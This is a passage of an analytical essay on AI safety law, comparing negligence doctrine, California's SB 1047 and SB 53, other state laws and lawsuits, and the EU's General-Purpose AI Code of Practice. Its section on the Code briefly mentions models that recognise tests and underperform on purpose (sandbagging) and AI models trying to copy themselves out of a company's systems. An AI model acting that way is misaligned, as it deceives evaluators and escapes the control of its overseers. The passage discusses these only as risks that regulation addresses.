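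Meta may accept audits as long as no regulator can hold it to them, which would suggest that the General-Purpose AI Code has real force, but it also had good reason to avoid antagonizing a White House that opposed the Code. Other developers found the Code tolerable. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code. That makes Kaplan's prediction look exaggerated, though OpenAI could have said the same about a code that required little of it.

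On balance, the complaints are good evidence that the Code is more specific than the Act, but weak evidence that it is demanding. They don't contradict the campaigners who say the drafters watered it down, because the Code could be stricter than the Act and still weaker than its earlier drafts. The Chamber compared the Code with the Act, while Caroli and Uuk compared it with those drafts.

### Where the two cases part

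Critics and defenders of deferral disagree about five things:

1. What open-ended duties demand. Critics expect a company to get away with ten easy questions, while defenders expect a court or regulator to ask what a careful developer would have done.
2. What delegated texts add. A code may contain real tests and deadlines, or it may hand the decision back to the company in longer sentences.
3. Who prevails in drafting. Companies bring more people and can threaten not to sign. Defenders put their trust in independent chairs and think that the companies' objections often fail.
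4. Whether anyone can enforce the result. Defenders think that a code gives the regulator something to measure a company against, but critics doubt that a regulator with few experts can prove that a test was inadequate.
5. Whether the detail arrives. The economic argument for deferral assumes that someone will eventually supply the missing content, and that they will do so before the harm that the law was meant to prevent.

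## What a duty of reasonable care requires of an AI developer

American courts have long experience with open-ended duties because negligence law consists largely of one. California already requires people to pay for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). This rule also covers AI developers, although it contains nothing about models or tests. Judges and juries decide what it requires case by case, usually after someone has been hurt, which is how Kaplow's standards work. Their methods give some idea of whether a developer could meet the duty with a test of ten easy questions.

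### Weighing a precaution against the harm

The best-known method comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, who had to decide in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) whether a barge's owner had been careless. In January 1944 the barge, the *Anna C*, was carrying flour when it broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had readjusted its ropes. A tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before.

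Hand found no general rule about when an attendant must be aboard. The owner's duty depended, he wrote, on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

The owner has a duty to take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in a more careful version of the test, the expected harm includes only the harm that the precaution would prevent, and P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

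Suppose a developer could add a filter that blocks requests for help with chemical weapons. The filter costs $20 million, and an attack carried out with the model's help would do $10 billion of damage, so the filter breaks even if it lowers the probability of an attack by 0.2 percentage points. If it lowers the probability by only 0.1 points, it prevents 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million of expected harm, and the developer may leave it out. If it lowers the probability by 0.5 points, it prevents $50 million of expected harm, and leaving it out is negligent.

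The duty therefore depends on how much the filter reduces the risk of an attack, which nobody knows well. Barges broke loose often enough for people in the harbour to estimate the odds roughly, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted chemical attacks. With 20 releases a year, even a 1% risk per release would lead to an attack only about once every five years, and it would take far longer to learn whether the filter had reduced that risk by 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points. At a trial, the developer's expert would argue for the lower figure and the injured party's expert for the higher one, and both might be sincere. The amount of damage is also a guess, and if it were $30 billion, the duty would require the filter even at a reduction of 0.1 points.

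Hand didn't assign numbers either. He observed that January days were short, that wartime traffic kept tugs moving barges in a hurry, and that the attendant had made up a story to explain his absence. He concluded that it was "a fair requirement" to have someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left open whether anyone had to be there at night. In practice, the formula gives a court a list of questions about what could go wrong, how badly, and how much of a burden it would have been to prevent it.

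The formula would count against the developer that asked only ten easy questions. A more thorough test costs very little compared with a $10 billion harm, so almost any plausible reduction in risk would justify it. The formula helps much less with the developer that ran the six-month test, got an ambiguous result and released the model anyway. Whether that was careless depends on how one interprets the result, and a jury would have to choose between experts who interpret it differently.

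### When the whole industry is careless

A developer might reply that its competitors ask the same ten questions. Hand had already dealt with this kind of defence in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs left Norfolk, Virginia, each towing three coal barges, and each lost a barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no radio receivers, so they could not hear the weather warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Tug owners had not generally adopted radios, so these owners had done roughly what others in their trade did.

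Hand still held them liable. Writing for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, he accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts ultimately decide what people must do, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

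This partly answers the critics' worry, since an industry can't lower its legal duty just by agreeing to do little. But Hand was writing about devices that were new and available. A developer can't be negligent for leaving out a test that nobody has invented, and if every company avoids research into better tests, a court may find no available test that the developer should have used. Judges also need some confidence to overrule an industry's engineers, and Hand himself suggested in the barge case that custom might settle whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night.

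Industry custom therefore remains powerful evidence. An injured party's lawyer can easily argue that a developer was careless if five others test their models for chemical-weapons risks and it does not. If no developer runs the test, the lawyer has to persuade a jury that the whole industry is careless. A court might also treat the EU's Code as evidence of careful practice, as Nemitz and Oueslati expected.

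### Too much care as well as too little

Companies must choose their precautions before a court decides what reasonable care required. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that this uncertainty can lead companies to do more than the law would ideally require, as well as less. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1984) discusses what this means for the law.

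In their model a company chooses how much risk to take, x. More risk brings it a larger gain, G(x), perhaps because it spends less on testing, and causes other people more expected harm, H(x). The company doesn't know where the court will draw the line, only the probability F(x) that a given level of risk will turn out to be too high. If a company that loses in court pays for the whole harm, it can expect to end up with

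G(x) − F(x) × H(x)

Society does best at the level x\* where a little more risk would add as much to the harm as to the gain. At that point, taking slightly more risk changes what the company can expect by

[1 − F(x\*)] × H′(x\*) − F′(x\*) × H(x\*)

where the primes mark how fast each quantity rises with risk. The part before the minus sign is the benefit of possibly escaping liability, since other people then bear the added harm. The part after it is the cost of becoming more likely to lose the case, and so to pay for all the harm. If the total is positive, the company takes too much risk. If it is negative, the company takes too little.

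If the filter lowers the probability of an attack from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents $50 million of expected harm and is worth its price. For another $20 million, the developer could pay chemists to review suspicious conversations. If that lowered the probability further, to 0.4%, it would prevent only $10 million of expected harm and wouldn't be worth it. All the figures below are invented, including the chances of losing in court if an attack occurs.

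| | No safeguard | Filter | Filter and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on safeguards | $0 | $20m | $40m |
| Expected harm to others | $100m | $50m | $40m |
| Chance of losing, strict court | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| Developer's expected cost, strict court | $90m | $50m | $42m |
| Chance of losing, lenient court | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Developer's expected cost, lenient court | $15m | $22.5m | $40.4m |

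The same legal wording could lead the developer to take different precautions, depending on the court. If the court is strict but unpredictable, the developer pays for the review as well as the filter, because the review makes losing very unlikely. If the court is lenient, the developer buys nothing, even though Hand's formula would require the filter.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on how courts calculate damages. If a careless company pays only for the harm beyond what a careful one would have caused, Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty leads only to too little care, because a company that falls just short of the standard pays almost nothing. They also assume that a company can pay what it owes. Suppose the developer is worth $2 billion and goes bankrupt if it owes more. Even under the strict court, its expected cost is then $18 million with no safeguard and $26 million with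 the filter, so it leaves the filter out. A vague duty may therefore make a rich and cautious company take too much care while hardly affecting a small one gambling on a single product.

### From assurance to care in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing to train a model. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a chemical weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. During 2024 lawmakers changed the bill's central test twice, each time making it easier for developers to meet.

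Under the March 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, a developer could avoid a long list of safeguards only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A later draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, changed the phrase to "provide reasonable assurance". By June the exemption was gone, and every covered developer needed a written safety protocol giving reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The August version replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout.

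Reasonable assurance depends on how confident the developer can be in the result, while reasonable care depends on what the developer did. A developer might run every test a careful company would run and still be unable to tell whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon. It could not have met the June text's requirement, because it could not honestly offer reasonable assurance. Under the August text, it could argue that it had done all that anyone could ask. When the science of testing is immature, the change makes the public bear more of the risk from dangers that tests can't rule out.

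The developer could not always have relied on that argument, because the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But lawmakers had softened the ban too. In June, it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. By August, the wording was "will cause or materially enable". The June version also required the protocol to identify specific test results that would be good enough. The August version instead required it to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk, so developers no longer had to set a pass mark before training began.

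A less noticed change affected how developers had to treat guidance that other bodies would issue later. The March version of the bill would have required many developers to implement all "covered guidance", including guidance from a planned state regulator and the federal standards institute. The final bill required developers only to "consider" such guidance, so they could have decided against following it, however strict it was.

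The August text told courts judging reasonable care to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. All of these were "relevant but not conclusive", so, as in *The T. J. Hooper*, a developer could not win simply by showing that it was no worse than its rivals.

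### What this added to negligence law

The phrase "reasonable care" added very little by itself. Nathan Calvin defended the standard in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, partly on the ground that it was already the most common test in tort law. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) likewise described the bill as largely clarifying what existing law meant for frontier developers.

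The bill's precise provisions added much more. A developer would have had to publish its safety protocol with sensitive parts removed, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. These duties would have helped with the weakest point of Hand's formula, the lack of evidence about probability. Someone injured by a model today must find out through litigation what the developer knew and which safeguards it rejected. Under SB 1047, the developer would already have had much of that on file, and the attorney general could have asked for the protocol and the audit report. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, thought in *Guide to SB 1047* that transparency was its main contribution, since a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would lose badly under existing law too.

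The bill also allowed the state to act before anyone was hurt, though people disagreed about how far. Brookings wrote that after the August changes the attorney general could sue only when a critical harm was imminent or had already happened, and called this the most significant amendment. The final text is less restrictive. It limited civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but it did not apply that condition to court orders, which it listed separately. Calvin noted that California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so an early order would have been possible but hard to get.

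The penalties were modest. The penalty for a first violation was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, so a developer that had spent $100 million on computing would have faced at most $10 million, half the price of the hypothetical filter. A developer could also have owed damages, which would have mattered far more for a $10 billion harm. The bill left other law in force, so a developer that complied with it could still have lost an ordinary negligence case.

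### The regulator goes and the auditors' rules become binding

The August package also removed the Frontier Model Division, the state body that would have supervised developers. Its most important tasks moved to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a board that grew from five members to nine. On its own, this looks like a clear loss, because a dedicated office would probably have developed expertise that a general agency lacks.

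But the same package would have let the agency make binding regulations for auditors, whereas the division could only have issued guidance to them. Annual audits would have started in 2026. The June text had required an auditor's certificate before a model's release, but only from 2028, and the amended bill dropped that requirement.

Binding rules for auditors could have restored some of the precision that the "reasonable care" standard had removed. If the agency had told auditors to check for a chemical-weapons test of a certain quality, developers would have had a strong reason to run one, even though the statute never mentioned it. Anthropic, the AI company whose suggestions led to many of the amendments, was uneasy about the agency's power to issue such rules. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, Anthropic's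 chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governor that this power might lead to well-defined rules for auditors or, if the agency used it badly, to audits that missed the core safety questions.

The bill required each protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. An auditor could therefore check fairly easily whether a developer had run the tests it promised, but deciding whether it had promised enough would have remained a matter of judgement, and eventually one for a court.

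### How people judged the bill

Brookings concluded that the change to reasonable care probably meant less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, because courts had centuries of precedents to draw on. This seems right about rigour but is less convincing about certainty. A developer's lawyers can learn from precedents about barges which questions a court will ask, but not how much chemical-weapons testing is enough.

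Brookings also suspected that lawmakers had dropped "reasonable assurance" partly because opponents misrepresented it. Critics had complained that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. But the bill expressly said it did not require certainty. If Brookings was right, lawmakers gave up a stricter test partly to satisfy a mistaken objection.

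Supporters mostly accepted the trade. Mowshowitz called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" and thought some of the compromises weakened the bill, but still considered it the best light-touch bill anyone was likely to get. Amodei called the new version "substantially improved" and thought its benefits likely outweighed its costs. He liked that it tied a company's liability to the quality of its safety protocol, which gave companies a reason to write a good one. Anthropic had helped shape the changes, so its approval is weak evidence that they kept the bill strong.

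The softer wording won over few opponents. Andrews reports in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which support openly available models, still found the definitions vague. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI safety instead of the states. Wiener called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure" that put into law what the largest companies had already promised to do.

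Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that a smaller model might be just as dangerous. The legislature had weakened the bill's main test by replacing "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, but that change did not address his objection, and reversing it would not have either.

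### Laws without a general duty of care

Colorado had already enacted a duty of care in May 2024, in a law about discrimination rather than catastrophe. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of unlawful bias. A developer that carried out the law's more specific duties, such as giving its customers documentation, was presumed to have been careful. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer was careless despite taking those steps, so the law tied its open-ended duty to precise steps more firmly than SB 1047's list of factors did.

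In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. This delayed the general duty of care along with the paperwork requirements, even though courts could have applied the duty without any paperwork.

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's newer approach, in which developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but New York kept its 72-hour deadline for those reports.

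Governor Newsom signed *California SB 53* (2025) a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law specifies what the framework must address but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards to use. The legislature mentions care in its findings, where it observes that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but this finding imposes no duty that the attorney general can enforce.

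A duty to follow one's own framework is easy to enforce if the framework is specific. If a developer promises to install the $20 million filter and doesn't, it has broken the law. But the duty also gives the developer a reason to promise less. It could commit itself only to "appropriate safeguards", or publish a revised framework without the filter. SB 1047 would have discouraged this, because a court judging reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol and compared it with those of other companies.

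SB 53's precise provisions also became weaker before enactment. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A $1 million penalty gives a developer little reason to keep a promise that costs $20 million to keep, although the risk to its reputation might still persuade it to do so.

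These bills don't fully fit the critics' view that companies benefit from vagueness. In New York, and in California between SB 1047 and SB 53, lawmakers dropped the open-ended ban on unreasonable risk and kept duties to publish and report. If vagueness always helped companies, the opposite would be more likely. Developers may dislike an open-ended ban because they can violate it even after meeting every publishing and reporting duty. But these are only two states, and their lawmakers may have had other reasons, such as wanting their rules to match.

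### The state lawsuits of 2026

States can sue AI companies under general law even without a special statute, and in 2026 they began to do so. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts in the complaint: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida's consumers, so it is relying directly on a general duty of care.

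The alleged harms differ from those that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs' complaint concentrates on ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint cites the suicide of a 16-year-old after long conversations with the chatbot, and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. A court can assess such cases much as Hand assessed the barge case, because it can examine the harm to victims, records of conversations and safeguards that the company could have added. It would have none of this evidence for a chemical attack that has not happened.

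Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts and under a different general duty. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. OpenAI replies that it has built parental controls and other protections for young users, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes its admission that "no system can be perfect".

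Consumer protection law is also open-ended, since a court must decide what counts as deceptive or unfair. But deception is often easier to prove than carelessness. The state can compare what a company told the public with what it knew, and needn't estimate how much another safeguard would have reduced the risk. Similar claims have succeeded before, winning $942 million from Meta. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Sums that large can change a company's behaviour even if the law doesn't specify any tests.

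Deception law punishes a company for what it said, so a developer that openly admitted it had barely tested its model would be hard to sue on that basis, though it might still be negligent. Published frameworks like those under SB 53 could help, because they give prosecutors more statements to check.

Xinhua reports that, in addition to honesty, some of the eight states are demanding restrictions on the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. If a judge granted such an order, OpenAI would have to meet a standard close to the "reasonable assurance" that California's lawmakers abandoned in August 2024, and possibly a stricter one.

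## What the EU Code adds to the AI Act's duties

Europe's lawmakers gave developers of the most capable models open-ended duties and left the detail to a code. One can see how much detail the Code supplied by comparing three texts: the European Parliament's position of June 2023, Article 55 of the AI Act as passed in 2024, and the Safety and Security chapter of the final Code. Critics of leaving detail to a code lack a baseline to compare it with. The Parliament's position comes closest, because it records what elected lawmakers wrote about these models before they agreed a text with the member states.

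### How the detail came to be left to a code

The European Parliament put its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which it called "foundation models", in a new Article 28b. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Article 28b, in the text the European Parliament adopted, would have covered every foundation model, including free and open-source ones. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, examine their data for bias, and design models with suitable levels of safety, predictability and "corrigibility", which roughly means that people can correct the model. Some duties were precise, such as registering the model in an EU database and keeping its technical documentation available for ten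 years.

Most of the article is vague. The word "appropriate" appears six times in its first three duties, where it describes the testing, the methods and the level of safety required of the model. Under the article alone, a developer could ask its model ten easy questions and call this "appropriate" testing, and nothing in the text would establish whether it was.

The Parliament had also deferred much of the detail. Its amendments gave a presumption of conformity to foundation models that followed harmonised standards, and let the Commission write common specifications if those standards came late or fell short. One duty, to use technical standards to reduce energy consumption, would not have applied until the standards bodies had published them. So even the Parliament's version would have left standards committees, which few academics or civil society groups join, to decide how much testing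 was enough.

In November 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act's final text, Italy, France and Germany proposed much lighter rules in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The compulsory part would have been a model card, a document describing what a model can do, where it fails and how its developer tested it. Developers' own best practices would have determined its contents. Companies would have faced no penalties at first, but if they repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period, the EU could then have designed sanctions. The governments also opposed a stricter tier for some foundation models.

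The governments got a code, but little else they had asked for. The Act has binding duties, a stricter tier for models with systemic risk, and fines. For a year the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them, which looks a bit like the governments' observation period, except that it ended on a date fixed in the law. More importantly, the governments' codes would have replaced legal duties, whereas the Code of 2025 describes how to fulfil duties that exist anyway. The paper is good evidence that some supporters of codes wanted weaker rules, but it provides much less evidence about whether the eventual Code was weak.

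### What Article 55 kept and dropped

Article 55, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers four duties. A provider must evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on.

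The Code is stricter than the Parliament's text in some respects. Article 28b only required providers to take the state of the art into account, and did not require them to report incidents. The Parliament did cut the reporting deadline for high-risk systems from fifteen days to three, according to Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher.

Lawmakers also gave up some of what Article 28b required. That article concerned the qualities of the finished model as well as the developer's conduct. Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk, concerns mainly the developer's conduct, and no longer requires the model itself to reach any level of safety or predictability. California's lawmakers made a similar change in SB 1047 when they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". European lawmakers made their change before anyone had started drafting the Code, so the Code's drafters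 aren't to blame for it.

### Sorting the Code's answers

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* takes 40 pages to explain how to fulfil the four duties of Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. But a long text can still leave the important decisions to somebody else, so it helps to sort the Code's answers into three classes:

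- **Fixed**: the Code itself contains the answer. For example, a company must give the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of approving it.
- **Company**: the company chooses the answer and must justify it to the AI Office.
- **Open**: the Code uses a word such as "appropriate" or "adequate" and goes little further.

Each of the five duties below raises at least two questions, and the Code often answers them differently.

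| Question | Article 28b (2023) | Article 55 (2024) | The Code (2025) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment: which risks? | "reasonably foreseeable risks" | "possible systemic risks" | Four named risks, plus any others the company identifies | Fixed |
| Risk assessment: which methods? | "appropriate methods" | "reflecting the state of the art" | "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations | Company |
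| Acceptable risk: where is the limit? | "appropriate levels" of safety | No limit stated | "appropriate systemic risk tiers" | Company |
| Acceptable risk: what if the model exceeds it? | Must comply before release | No condition on release | May "only proceed" if the risk is acceptable | Fixed |
| External evaluation: is it compulsory? | An example of a suitable method | Not mentioned | Yes, with two exceptions | Fixed |
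| External evaluation: how much access? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "adequate access" | Open |
| Security: against whom at least? | "appropriate levels" of cybersecurity | "adequate level" | Insiders and a defined group of outside attackers | Fixed |
| Security: against whom else? | As above | As above | "other expected threat actors" | Company |
| Incidents: how soon? | No duty | "without undue delay" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Fixed |
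| Incidents: in how much detail? | No duty | "relevant information" | "appropriate for the severity of the incident" | Open |

The Code settles half of the questions, far more than Article 55 does alone. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, which is probably the most important question.

### Testing for risk

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A signatory therefore can't skip chemical weapons, or the attack on a power station that the first version of the invented bill failed to cover.

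The company must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes threats to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, but the company judges which of these its model poses. The Parliament's Article 28b named the environment and democracy in the same sentence as safety, so the Code gives the company more discretion on these subjects than Article 28b did.

The Code describes the qualities that a chemical-weapons test must have but does not provide the test itself. The evaluations must be at least state-of-the-art and cover the kinds of input that matter for the risk, so a list of written questions would not be enough for a model that can also give advice about a photograph of laboratory equipment. Testers must try at least as hard to get dangerous answers out of the model as a relevant attacker would. They must also reduce the chance that the model recognises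 the test and underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results.

The test with ten easy questions would fail most of these requirements, and the AI Office would learn this from the Model Report, which a signatory must submit by the time it releases a model. The report must contain the results of the signatory's evaluations, an account of how it ran them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. For a ten-question test, the samples would cover at least half the questions. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

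The Code is less strict about how long testing should take and how precisely developers must estimate risk. It suggests at least 20 business days for testing most risks and methods, but only as an example, and a thorough test might take much longer. The developer must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, the same two quantities that Learned Hand multiplied in the barge case, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. An official can't tell from that rating whether the developer means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and may have to ask.

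### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Article 28b barred a provider from releasing a model until it had met the article's requirements, including "appropriate levels" of safety. Article 55 has no such condition. The Code restored one by allowing a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

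But the criteria in the company's own framework determine what counts as "acceptable". For each of the four named risks, the framework's measurable tiers must describe what a model can do and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Code's glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, but it doesn't define "acceptable".

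Suppose one developer won't release a model that would save a trained chemist at least a month of work on a weapon. Another won't release a model that would let a beginner make the weapon without any other help. Both test the same model and find that it would save the chemist two months but would not let the beginner finish the weapon. The first developer must hold the model back or add safeguards, while the second may release it as it is. Both developers have set measurable tiers and obeyed the rule on release.

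The second developer must still explain to the AI Office in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large a safety margin it used, and which foreseeable changes would make its reasoning fail. The office can object that two months of a chemist's time is too much. The explanation gives the office something specific to dispute, which it would not have under Article 55 alone, but the Code doesn't settle who is right.

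The developer can also redefine a tier later, even when its next model is about to reach that tier. It must give the AI Office the new framework, with a record of what changed and why, within five business days of approving it. The Code is still stricter than California's SB 53 in one important respect, because a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria may not go ahead.

### Letting outsiders test the model

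Of the five duties, external evaluation is probably the one where the Code adds most to the legislation. Article 28b mentioned independent experts twice, both times after "such as", so a provider could have complied without them. Article 55 doesn't mention them. Recital 114, part of the Act's introductory text, refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which a provider could satisfy with its own staff.

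Under the Code, both the company's own testers and qualified outsiders must evaluate the model for each systemic risk. The outsiders must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management. The US Chamber of Commerce had complained about a requirement to accept tests by undefined outside parties. The final text kept the requirement but defined who those parties could be.

A company can go without external evaluation in two situations. The first is when it can't find a qualified evaluator, for instance after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which broadly means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the company has no reason to expect a materially greater risk.

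The second exception has a gap. Unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, the older model can qualify as a safe reference merely because it was on the market before July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's assessment. This matters little for the most advanced models, which by definition can do more than the old ones, but more for the smaller models that a developer sells alongside them.

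The company also chooses the evaluators, although it must explain its choice, and it only has to give them "adequate" access and time. That could mean a month with a version of the model that has no safeguards, or a week with the public version. The Code is more definite about the period after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow some basic rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

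### Protecting the model from theft

What counts as "adequate" cybersecurity depends on who is attacking. The Code lets the company choose which attackers to defend against but requires it to include two groups. The first is insiders, a term that covers both employees and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The second is outside attackers without government backing. The glossary describes them as about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, starting with good attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

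A company whose defences a small criminal gang could defeat in a week would therefore fall short, even if it considered them adequate. It is less clear whether a company must defend against a hostile government, which can spend far more than €1 million. The Code does not name governments, but it requires protection against "other expected threat actors", and the company must consider its models' capabilities when deciding who they are. If it leaves governments out, the AI Office can ask why.

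Many of the Code's safeguards are specific, such as multi-factor authentication, background checks on staff who can reach unreleased models, and a review at least every six months of who has access. A company may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same purpose if it justifies the change. The Code requires several measures, including outside security reviews, only "as appropriate".

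The security commitment exempts models that are less capable than at least one freely downloadable model. The exemption makes sense because a thief could download the more capable model instead. As open models improve, more closed models can become exempt.

### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting is where the drafters replaced vague words with numbers most completely. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

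- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved in an incident is enough to trigger the duty to report. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The scheme makes the kind of fine distinctions that Kaplow associated with judges, but companies can read them in advance.

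Some of the Code's deadlines are long. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report, which is shorter than three of the Code's four deadlines. A company that learns of a death on Monday, and already knows that its model was involved, could argue that the Code gives it ten days, until Thursday of the following week. Without the Code, the AI Office might have called such a wait an undue delay. The Code partly addresses this by repeating "without undue delay" in its general commitment, so the ten days are better read as an outer limit than as permission to wait.

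The period for reporting an incident also begins only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which could give it a reason not to look for incidents. The drafters therefore required signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases.

A failed test before release doesn't trigger any of these deadlines, though it triggered the 72-hour deadline in the invented bill. Nobody has been harmed, so there is no serious incident to report. The result belongs in the Model Report, and if the developer spends three months fixing the problem before releasing the model, the AI Office may not learn of the failure until the release.

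### What "appropriate" means in the Code

The Code's glossary defines a measure as appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it is a best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt objected that the Code lets providers choose the measures they consider appropriate. Providers do choose first, but the definition does not refer to what they think.

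The glossary also distinguishes "best practice" from "state of the art", two terms that people often use interchangeably. Best practice is the method that providers of such models accept as the best at the time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice.

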